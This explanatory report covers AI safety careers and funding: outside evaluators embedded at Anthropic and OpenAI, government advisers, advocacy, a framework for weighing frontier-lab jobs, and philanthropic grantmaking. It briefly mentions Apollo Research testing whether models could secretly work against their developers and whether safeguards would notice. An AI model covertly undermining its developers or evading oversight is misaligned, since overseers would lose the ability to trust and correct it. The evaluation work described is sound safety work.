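Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but are employed by another organisation. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six METR staff at Anthropic have tools comparable to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that Anthropic's staff may talk to the evaluators as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The evaluators cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

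When Anthropic redacts part of a report, METR may publicly call the redaction unjustified as long as it doesn't reveal what was in the passage. This right is valuable because even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as METR's autumn assessment of automated research showed.

Only METR has this much freedom. Infobae describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. At the lowest, groups such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators at the middle level see more and can publish without permission, but they don't have an employee's access.

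Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements that it announced on 16 November give them less.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic withholds some categories of information and can redact reports |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; restricted contact with staff |
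| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; the two sides have yet to agree the scope of a second assessment |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about models that only OpenAI staff use |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The computations inside models, to monitor and correct training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

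Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are the most fully described. Apollo says it will publish two reports, including a list of questions it couldn't answer. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

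Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when assessors are approached by an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance, they must involve the company before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the staff messaging platform. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

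Critics also question who controls the investigations. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it isn't neutral, but the assessors' own announcements support much of its description. Zvi welcomes the four projects and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but he points out that none of the projects will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

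These terms should let the assessors answer the questions they have agreed on with OpenAI. The assessors are much less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to ask about, which an employee might hear about over lunch. Some insiders had pressed for more. Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that in his last week he saw outside auditors bargaining for slightly better access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

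Even with better access, outsiders would struggle with the amount of material. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, a staff member at the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people can't audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time just keeping up. Security firms have an interest in larger audits, but the investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports the point. The three researchers had so much to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes one of them, Greenblatt, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

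AVERI, an organisation that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January, is trying to set common standards for this work (MINT Lab, *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, 2026). Its founding paper, which had 47 co-authors, defines four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. Evaluators sometimes need to keep their test questions secret from a company, which could otherwise train its model to answer them. MINT Lab quotes Google DeepMind staff on a form of testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

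### Advising governments

The LessWrong essay argues that the people who design AI regulations and check whether companies obey them should have no ties to a frontier company, and that even having once worked at one might rule someone out. Its example is Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose him to lead the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, but replaced him within days.

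Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that Burns was still onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, Burns had already taken office, and reports at the time suggested that the administration forced him out because he had worked at Anthropic, which it was in a dispute with. The essay quotes Dean Ball, who thought this was obvious and that a liberal administration would have done the same to a safety researcher from xAI.

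The department dropped Burns, most likely because of his link to Anthropic, though the government hasn't publicly said so. A company background doesn't always disqualify a candidate, since Christiano had worked at OpenAI and still became the centre's head of safety. The greater danger seems to be a connection to a company that the government of the day dislikes, which nobody can predict when they accept a job.

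Officials with no company ties can still depend on politicians. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the centre, now under a new name, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Fall resigned after three months. Former officials said the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

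Outside groups can supply some of the missing advice. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face attack in September. But these groups have company ties as well. Transformer reports that METR's founder and several of its researchers came from frontier companies, and that many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends or partners who work at one. According to a report that Zvi cites, OpenAI also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire became an assessor, though Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down. Governments will struggle to find advisers who understand frontier models and have never depended on the people who build them.

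### Informing the public, and the case for a broader movement

Outsiders can speak to the public without asking an employer's permission. The LessWrong essay advises them to protect their reputation for saying what they believe and why, even if it means losing friendly relations with companies. METR's admission about unflattering claims shows that such candour can be hard for an organisation that depends on the companies for access.

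Gabriel Alfour, who works with the campaign group ControlAI, thinks the safety community has been too timid about addressing people directly. His *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* (2026) describes reaching voters through advertisements and politicians through unsolicited emails, then telling them about the risks. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 backed its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. Lawmakers who agree to a briefing are probably more sympathetic than average, and backing a campaign is much easier than passing a law. The result is still striking, and ControlAI needed no access to a frontier model to achieve it.

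Transformer argues that the field needs a much larger public base more than it needs better-placed experts. Investors and AI executives already back a political fund network that claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks Congress will legislate in response to whichever constituencies organise, and that the laws will leave out the safety community's concerns if it isn't one of them. Experts who work with the companies may also struggle to win the public's trust. Daniel Filan, a METR researcher, compared the field's position to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

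The field's own causes don't yet draw crowds. A protest against the AI race outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. Yet an NBC News poll found that American voters viewed AI more negatively, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. They mostly worry about things other than existential risk, which came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group in a 2025 survey by Seismic. Advocates of a broad movement therefore want to start with jobs, surveillance and children's safety, and to present loss of control over AI as part of the same problem of unaccountable companies.

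Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, rejects this strategy. He told Transformer that a coalition built on everyone's grievances would end up dropping the issue of existential risk, because policies that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, aren't necessarily good ones. He thinks the community's main assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, faced this risk in 2025, when it parted with its new director of public engagement about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had emerged in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. He said he regretted the wording.

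A popular movement would probably put existential risk low on its list, as Leicht argues, but the public already does, and politicians have little reason to impose costly rules for the sake of a few thousand researchers. Yudkowsky and Soares, who long preferred quiet persuasion, now campaign in public, and in February 2026 they met Sanders at the offices of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If a popular movement does win a law, somebody will have to write tests that a company can't easily game, and many of the people who can write them are employed by the AI companies or need the companies' permission to see the models.

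## Choosing a job

Anyone with an offer from a frontier AI company has several effects to weigh. The work may reduce risk directly. It may also help the company build dangerous systems sooner, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. And it builds career capital, the skills, contacts and reputation that make a person's later work more effective. One rough way to add these up is

value = s × (R − A) + C

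Here R is the risk that the work removes, A is the risk it adds by speeding up development, and C is the value of the career capital. The factor s is the share of the work that would not happen if the person turned the job down, so it is 1 for someone irreplaceable and 0 for someone whose replacement would do exactly the same work. A job is worth taking if its value is higher than that of the person's best alternative.

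Suppose an engineer who worries about AI has three offers, with these invented numbers in arbitrary units:

| Job | R | A | s | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety role at a frontier company | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Capabilities role at the same company | 2 | 12 | 0.5 | 4 | −1 |
| Testing models at a nonprofit | 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |

The safety role scores slightly higher than the nonprofit. The capabilities role does harm overall, even though the engineer would sometimes persuade colleagues to be careful. If the engineer were fully replaceable in that job (s = 0), they would do no harm there, but they would gain only career capital worth 4, which is still less than the nonprofit offers.

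The answer reverses if faster development at this company makes the world safer. Suppose the company is so much more careful than its rivals that its progress reduces risk by as much as the table assumes it adds. The capabilities role is then worth 0.5 × (2 + 12) + 4 = 11, and the safety role 0.5 × (10 + 3) + 2 = 8.5. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore give opposite advice if they disagree about whether this company's progress adds to risk or reduces it. A smaller change favours the nonprofit, which comes out ahead if the safety role's A is above 5 instead of 3.

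Nobody can measure these quantities, but writing them down shows which disagreements matter. When Carlsmith decided to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave, he considered an objection to his own R. Most of the danger may come from models that disobey their instructions, so better instructions would do little good. He gave this some weight and took the job anyway. He also judged the value of his work separately from the value of his employer. He thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, but he knows people who do good work at institutions he considers much more likely to be harmful, so a different view of Anthropic would not have been enough to decide whether he took the job.

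### How safety work speeds up development

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example of safety work that also made AI more powerful. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended the work he did on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, though he didn't think progress on the technique was automatically progress on alignment.

In the comments, a critic argued that RLHF was the main difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that its release was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT surprised people mainly because language models were already much better than the public realised, and that another product would soon have closed that gap. He expected training on good examples of dialogue would have worked about as well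 as RLHF. The critic later pointed out that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, apparently built without RLHF, behaved much worse.

Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they put numbers on the delay. Christiano guessed that powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Christiano thought the better objection to his record was that people motivated by safety had helped train large language models at all.

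If 1,100 people work on AI safety, each week lost means losing about 21 person-years of safety research. Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT then comes to between 21 and 85 person-years of lost work, and the critic's to between 170 and 340. RLHF was a good use of safety researchers' time only if the control it gave people over their models was worth more than RLHF's share of that loss.

The same reasoning gives a crude estimate of the harm one capabilities researcher does. Suppose the pace of development is proportional to the number of people working on it. One more person among 100,000 brings each year's progress forward by a hundred-thousandth of a year, and every safety researcher loses that much time. So for each year the newcomer works,

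lost safety work in person-years = safety researchers ÷ capabilities researchers

With 1,100 safety researchers and Aschenbrenner's figure of 100,000 people doing capabilities research, each year that one more person works on capabilities means a loss of 0.011 person-years of safety research, or about four days. The loss rises to nearly three months if only 5,000 people set the pace, and to 11 person-years if only about 100 do, which is the Brookings commentary's estimate of how many people know how to make a state-of-the-art model. An ordinary employee could plausibly make up for four days, but one of those 100 would have to be extraordinarily useful to safety in some other way to make up for 11 person-years.

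This calculation probably understates the harm because it leaves out the danger of the systems themselves and the way one company's progress spurs its rivals. But it overstates the effect of extra staff if computing power is what limits development.

An anonymous expert quoted by 80,000 Hours made a similar argument based on the roughly 6,000 authors who attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021. One more would increase their number by only 1/6,000, while a safety-minded person could learn a great deal from the work. 80,000 Hours sees some merit in this argument but is wary of it because people could use the same reasoning to justify unethical work. It recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere first.

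### When speed may do little harm

Jobs at the same company differ greatly in how much they speed up AI development. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting a model from theft does good even at an irresponsible company, while a communications job there does not. Among technical jobs, its 2024 review considered larger training runs the biggest source of acceleration, and fine-tuning and building applications a smaller one. That ranking is outdated, because the reinforcement learning that OpenAI paused in August 2026, like fine-tuning, comes after a model's initial training. A job in "post-training" may therefore now be near the centre of capabilities work.

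Slower progress could also make later progress more abrupt. If computing capacity keeps growing while AI research stalls, researchers who solve the remaining problems could suddenly run far more powerful systems, with little time to study intermediate ones. People call this a hardware overhang. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, objected that computing capacity doesn't grow on its own. AI companies were buying chips faster than Nvidia could supply them, which gave chipmakers a reason to expand. 80,000 Hours similarly notes that OpenAI has argued for early development on these grounds while Altman pursued large computing ventures. If demand from AI companies drives the growth in computing, slowing the companies would also slow that growth.

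The other defence of speed is that a careful company needs to stay ahead of careless ones. As 80,000 Hours acknowledges, this works only if a careful company exists. Ellen noted that staff at each leading company could make the same argument about the others. They can't all be right, and if they all act on it, the race will speed up.

An applicant therefore needs evidence about the company that doesn't come from its recruiters. In *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, 80,000 Hours co-founder Benjamin Todd complained that much reasoning on the subject amounts to liking a company's "vibes". He recommends looking at specific decisions to see whether the leaders chose the hard option when it meant giving something up, and whether they kept their commitments. By that test, OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team counts against it and its shelving of GPT-6.1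 Astra counts in its favour.

### Whether someone else would do it anyway

The usual excuse for taking a job that one thinks is harmful is that somebody else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours argues that the runner-up would probably do the work less well. It also notes that frontier companies pay high salaries and hire quickly, which suggests they can't find enough good people. If so, one more qualified applicant means more work gets done. Finally, it argues that ordinary morality gives people a reason not to do harmful work themselves, even if somebody else would.

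The effect of taking a job also depends on what the runner-up does next. If the runner-up for a capabilities post goes to a rival company, the industry gains a whole researcher, not just the difference between two candidates. Similarly, a good candidate who loses a safety post to someone slightly better may take another safety post, so a low s can understate how much the successful applicant adds to the field.

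A commenter on Ellen's post used replaceability to defend even capabilities jobs, arguing that somebody else would do the technical work about as well but without the same concern about risk. A worried capabilities engineer also sees projects that the safety team may not hear about. And colleagues find it easier to dismiss warnings from people whose whole job is safety.

This defence works only if a replacement could do the engineer's technical work equally well but would have less influence on the company's decisions. Yet colleagues listen most to high performers, as 80,000 Hours points out, and high performers are the hardest to replace. An engineer good enough to influence those decisions probably also speeds up the company's AI development.

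Ellen thinks it is a mistake to treat the choice as an individual one. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations said publicly that working for these companies had turned out to be harmful, a whole community might stop supplying the companies with talent and start trying to restrict them. Replaceability is a weaker argument against such a boycott, because the companies would have to replace hundreds of skilled people at once. But the boycott would also remove people from the safety teams, and it might not slow the companies enough to compensate.

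### What 80,000 Hours has advised

In the first version of its review, from June 2023, 80,000 Hours wrote that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed reasonably inclined towards safety, and that many roles advancing capabilities, especially junior ones, would not be harmful. It was less sure about the ethics. For a companion article, it asked 22 well-informed people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should be open to capabilities work. The 11 who replied disagreed with one another, and 80,000 Hours published their answers.

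The August 2024 revision followed the attempt to remove Altman and the resignations from Superalignment. It no longer contained the reassurance about junior capabilities roles. It instead warned that the overwhelming majority of jobs at frontier companies probably speed up development, and advised readers to avoid them unless they "feel awesome" about the company as a force for good. The roles it favoured were:

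- technical safety research and engineering, including interpretability and working out how a model could cause harm
- some governance research and advocacy
- designing and carrying out company policies for releasing models safely
- information security, such as preventing the theft of models

Its overall verdict was still "it's complicated". It recommended comparing any offer with jobs at government institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and universities, or at companies that build useful products without advancing the frontier.

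80,000 Hours has since put far more emphasis on AI, but its advice on frontier companies has changed less. In 2025 it narrowed its strategy to focus on advanced AI, which it called a bet that might not pay off. In July 2026 it announced in *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* that the board would stop listing senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board's manager thought it quite plausible that AI would transform the world within five years, and wanted experienced people to work on that. 80,000 Hours kept listing junior jobs in the other fields because they build skills and habits that people can later bring to AI.

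In May 2026, Todd again said that the answer is complicated. He thinks much of the disagreement comes from how likely people think a catastrophe is. Those who believe alignment research has no real chance of working see an indefinite pause as the only hope, so they consider a job at a frontier company useless or even harmful. Those who expect AI to arrive anyway, and think humanity will probably cope, are keener to improve the odds from inside a company. He also told listeners to distrust the conclusion that the best way to help the world is to join a famous, fast-growing company that pays very well, because it is so convenient to believe. He said anyone who reaches that conclusion should have a concrete plan that only works from inside.

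80,000 Hours has a more urgent message for people who already work at frontier companies. Its *What should you do next?* tells them that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Two of its examples are former OpenAI employees: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote a widely read forecast. Both did the work it praises after leaving, so they are better evidence for the career capital a company offers than for staying there. 80,000 Hours also credits current OpenAI staff with getting the company to clarify its political activities and make commitments about them.

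### The case for refusing

Ellen's main technical objection is that safety researchers at these companies can't catch up. They try to invent general methods for containing AI models while other engineers make the models more complex and connect them to more of the outside world. Even research on a model's dangers can give colleagues ideas for new capabilities. Employers can also reassign staff to work they didn't join to do. Ellen had heard secondhand that Google was making DeepMind's safety researchers spend some of their time on its Gemini models, but said he couldn't confirm it.

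Another critic advises against joining an AI company whenever a software engineer asks, and considers the plan to raise the alarm from inside unrealistic. Companies share their most sensitive information only with senior people. An employee can blow the whistle only once, because the company will then keep them away from anything important. Evidence that alarms a researcher may not convince a politician, so the employee is likely to wait for clearer evidence until it is too late.

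The events of 2026 support only part of this argument. Coxon's resignation showed that a newcomer with no secrets to disclose can get people to listen. Seniority therefore mattered less than the critic expected, although Coxon could get attention this way only once.

The same critic doubts that frontier companies are good places to learn, because they have high turnover, confusing hierarchies and little time for mentoring. Anyone able to get a research job there can probably already do good research elsewhere. The company may also own any insight an employee has, and can forbid them from taking it to another organisation. The critic would rather such people worked on policy and the technical means of enforcing it.

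Hilton, replying to Ellen for 80,000 Hours in 2024, maintained that working at a frontier company could be the best next step for some readers, even in a role outside safety. Todd replies to such objections that a world in which no leading company employs anyone worried about safety is frightening too. He wants some people to prepare for a pause and others to prepare for no pause, because nobody knows which will happen.

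OpenAI's testers kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market, which would be odd if safety teams only gave companies an excuse to continue, as the critics claim. But OpenAI released a successor within two months, so holding back one model is compatible with the critics' larger claim. The evidence favours safety jobs over capabilities jobs more clearly than it favours joining a company over staying out.

### The dispute over the job board

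Advertising a job to thousands of strangers is a different decision from taking it yourself. In May 2023, Ellen wrote to 80,000 Hours to complain that its job board listed jobs at AI companies that had little to do with safety. The organisation removed one of them, a software engineering job on a team that collected human data. Nine months later, he found that the board still listed jobs such as product engineering, prompt engineering and IT support, described as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems. He suspected that many readers clicked through to the application without seeing the review's warnings.

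After the departures from OpenAI in May 2024, the 80,000 Hours job board cut its OpenAI listings to security and direct safety work. Raemon (2024) argued in *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* that it should remove those as well. Raemon thought OpenAI's descriptions of its own jobs were untrustworthy because the company had broken its promise to the Superalignment team and made secret agreements with former staff. Some people might still do good there, but they would need unusual skill and a detailed understanding of the company, which a job advertisement can't supply.

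The board's manager agreed that OpenAI had behaved badly and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. He kept the listings because the board recommends roles without endorsing employers. He argued that security staff do useful work even at a reckless company, because it is better for its models to be protected than stolen. He judged safety jobs largely by OpenAI's description of each team, and said he would reconsider if its published research stopped matching that description.

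Raemon asked how the job board would notice if OpenAI labelled ordinary product work "alignment". Another commenter asked whom the listing was meant to help. OpenAI is so famous that someone who learns of its vacancies from a job board probably isn't the independent-minded expert who could do good there, while a hesitant applicant may take the listing as approval. The job board reworded its disclaimers but kept the jobs listed.

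The manager's argument is stronger than Raemon's for security jobs, because those jobs reduce risk almost regardless of what the company's leaders intend. Raemon's objection is harder to answer for alignment jobs. Their value depends on whether the company will use the results and whether the new employee can resist pressure, and someone reading the advertisement doesn't know either of these things.

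### Junior researchers, senior researchers and policy specialists

Career capital matters most to people starting their careers, because their work does little good or harm yet. Suppose the engineer in the example were a junior whose direct effects, R and A, were a fifth as large. The capabilities role would be worth 3, the safety role 2.7 and the nonprofit 1.7. Suppose also that the table's figures for career capital assume four years in which to use it. If AI took over most research after two years, the career capital would be worth half as much, making the capabilities role worth 1, the safety role 1.7 and the nonprofit 1.2.

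The plan of working on capabilities now and safety later is weaker if AI research will soon be automated. Jack Clark of Anthropic puts the chance of that happening by the end of 2028 at 60%, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in May 2026. The plan also fails if financial incentives to stay keep the person from ever making the switch. A junior researcher should usually prefer the job with the best supervision on safety work, wherever it is. That may well be at a company, because outside organisations have so few senior people to supervise newcomers.

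A senior researcher is harder to replace, so their choice of job matters more. With s at 0.9 and the original figures, the safety role is worth 8.3 and the nonprofit 7.3, but the capabilities role falls to −5. A researcher who already leads a team outside industry would also leave its junior members without guidance by joining a company. Jobs outside industry can be very good. According to Todd, METR had about 20 useful projects it wanted to do and enough staff for two or three. A senior person who does join a company has more power to negotiate over resources and publication, and should do so before accepting, when the company is most willing to make concessions.

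Policy specialists have the weakest reason to join a frontier company. Understanding how one works is valuable to them, and 80,000 Hours credits company policy staff with useful contributions to the US government's 2023 executive order on AI. But these staff help companies write the rules for themselves and their competitors, and a later government may distrust anyone who has done so, as Burns discovered. Todd says few people understand both the technology and the government. He wants more work on tracking the computing power used for large training runs, on a way to shut it off in an emergency, and on plans for what happens if a model behaves dangerously. Most of this work needs officials and independent experts. Leaving a senior government post for a company would usually be a mistake, but a recent graduate has less influence to give up and more years to use what they learn there.

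### Safeguards for people who join

Todd suggests that people write down, before starting a job, what would make them leave, in the form "if this happens, I will do this", and give the promise to a friend. Standards tend to slip gradually, so that each compromise looks small beside the last. The conditions work best if they describe events that are hard to reinterpret, such as the company releasing a model that it should hold back under its own safety rules, or a manager moving the person from safety to capabilities work.

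Some conditions for resigning are hard to set in advance. In an interview that a commenter quotes under Carlsmith's essay, Karnofsky declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop development if he ran an AI company. He said he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, his decision would depend on whether rivals and governments would respond to the stop by acting or just laugh at it. In such cases, an employee can promise to discuss the situation with particular people within a week, instead of promising to resign.

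Those people should work elsewhere and own no shares in the company. Todd warns that most friends will go along with whatever one decides, so the few willing to object are valuable. In the job board dispute, one commenter described a friend who had thought carefully about working at OpenAI and concluded that the work was good for alignment. A few months after leaving, the friend was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. This is only one anecdote, but nobody can rely on noticing such a change in their own judgment.

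Savings make it possible to act on the advice. The 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours review recommended saving enough to live on for 6 to 12 months, whatever one's career. Someone who spends $10,000 a month needs $60,000 to $120,000. Someone used to spending $25,000 a month needs up to $300,000, and may find that no nonprofit job pays enough to cover their expenses afterwards. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. One Anthropic employee who replied to him had gone further and made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity.

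Applicants should review the contract carefully before signing it. Carlsmith spent some time settling what he could publish. Anthropic must approve what he writes about his work there, but he can write freely about everything else, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He would consider it a strong reason to leave if he could no longer write in public as much as he wants. Other applicants should find out whether they will have to sign a non-disparagement agreement, whether the company can cancel shares they have already earned, and who may change their role. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, anyone whose work involves outside evaluators should also ask for written rules on what they may tell those evaluators. A manager's informal promise is not enough, because the manager may leave before it is needed.

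## Funding the field inside and outside companies

Philanthropists usually pay the people who turn down a company's salary to work on AI safety elsewhere. The largest philanthropic funder by far is Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million in August. Its largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

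### Who pays

*AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from the summer of 2026, collects figures for the other main funders. Many of these figures are best guesses from public statements. The table uses Coefficient's own figures for its row and the digest's for the rest.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What to know about the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351m | over $1bn | The digest puts 2025 at $400m, from public grants |
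| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Mostly other donors' money, given on its advice; 2026 is a half-year figure doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | From a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $30m | Money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic |
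| Six smaller funders | under $30m | $50m or more | Includes two that began making grants in 2026 |

Philanthropists gave about $500 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. Coefficient's share is falling from about 70% to 56%, but it still decides where more than half of the money goes.

The OpenAI Foundation could change that. It owns about a quarter of OpenAI, a stake worth $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes The New York Times. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of the stake. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants. He didn't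 name the recipients or say how much would go to model safety, one of the programme's four areas. The foundation expects to spend $25 billion on resilience and curing diseases but has set no date.

Governments seem to spend much less. The American centre that tests AI models has $10 million a year, and the UK's AI Security Institute has about eight times as much. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which funds outside research. Particle.news's *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project* reports that the project has more than £27 million and that its first round funded 60 research efforts in eight countries. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the money.

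The companies' own spending is the biggest gap in the funding figures. Zaremba writes only that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety, and Anthropic's draft prospectus gave no figure for its safety spending. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four companies. If we assume each costs $1 million a year in pay, shares and overheads, they would cost $373 million a year before any computing, about as much as Coefficient gave the field in 2025.

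### How a donation becomes research

Philanthropic money has grown about 3.6-fold in a year, while McAleese's trend implies that the number of technical researchers grew by about a fifth. Some of the extra money will pay for computing and higher salaries. Someone has to find new projects for much of the rest.

Julian Hazell, who worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient for two and a half years, describes two ways of doing the job in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026). In passive grantmaking, an organisation sends a proposal, and the grantmaker investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues. The grantmaker can also ask for a bigger budget or make the second half of the money depend on results. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker decides what the field lacks, designs a project to supply it and looks for someone to run it. Hazell gives MATS as an example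 of what a small grant can start. Coefficient first gave it $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project by some students, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now trains around 100 people at a time.

Hazell guessed that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He spent 20 minutes on the estimate and had little confidence in it. Including programme leaders and advisers, his estimate was 70 to 90. The funders' digest lists 70 AI safety staff at Coefficient alone, but that presumably includes managers and support staff. If 30 to 60 people direct $1.8 billion a year, that is $30 million to $60 million each.

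At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected, or wait too long, because nobody had time to assess them. Coefficient has since sped up. A typical grant now needs the approval of only one person besides its investigator, and Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him. It says staff time is still the main limit on its impact.

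Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. He argues that without that hire, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The grantmaker therefore contributes the value of avoiding that delay, which is less than $30 million but still large. If money loses a fifth of its usefulness for each year it goes unspent, granting $30 million a year sooner does as much good as a new $6 million donation.

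Some readers of lukeprog's post doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. Marcus Abramovitch extended McAleese's count to about 1,400 people, divided it by 50 grantmakers and got 28 people per grantmaker. That seemed manageable, especially since companies and governments pay many of the 28 and many grants are renewals. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant people are those who could work on safety if funded, and that finding them takes far longer than renewing a grant. This is a good answer for active grantmaking, but it doesn't explain why proposals from established organisations would have to wait.

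Scott Alexander named five organisations, including METR, Apollo Research and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hires people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to pick such grants, and he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same. lukeprog gave several possible reasons but didn't discuss the five groups individually. Some organisations want money from other funders, and some are waiting for Coefficient to look at them. Others could put more money to good use, but not good enough to meet Coefficient's standard.

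If Coefficient knows of a decent use for $10 million and declines to fund it, part of the problem is a shortage of excellent projects. Favaloro, who made technical safety grants there when it was still called Open Philanthropy, said his team had too few grantmakers, but also found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund when it looked for grants it was missing. Another reader asked why Coefficient didn't investigate grants less thoroughly instead of hiring more people, and Hazell thought funders were already less demanding than a year earlier.

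Alexander also complained that organisations plead for staff and then reject thousands of able applicants. lukeprog answered that Coefficient often hires generalists straight from university, though someone later pointed out that the four he named had all gone to Harvard or Oxford. Like research organisations, Coefficient can take on only so many juniors before it needs more managers.

80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone. 80,000 Hours discloses that it gets most of its funding from Coefficient. Most of the people who describe the shortage work for or depend on the organisation that is hiring, so they see the problem up close but have a reason to emphasise it.

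### Pay inside and outside companies

Marketplace interviewed Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year. He took a fellowship at Pivotal, a safety nonprofit, for about $65,000. This was one person's choice between an ordinary engineering job and a training post, so the three-to-one pay ratio is only a rough guide for junior staff.

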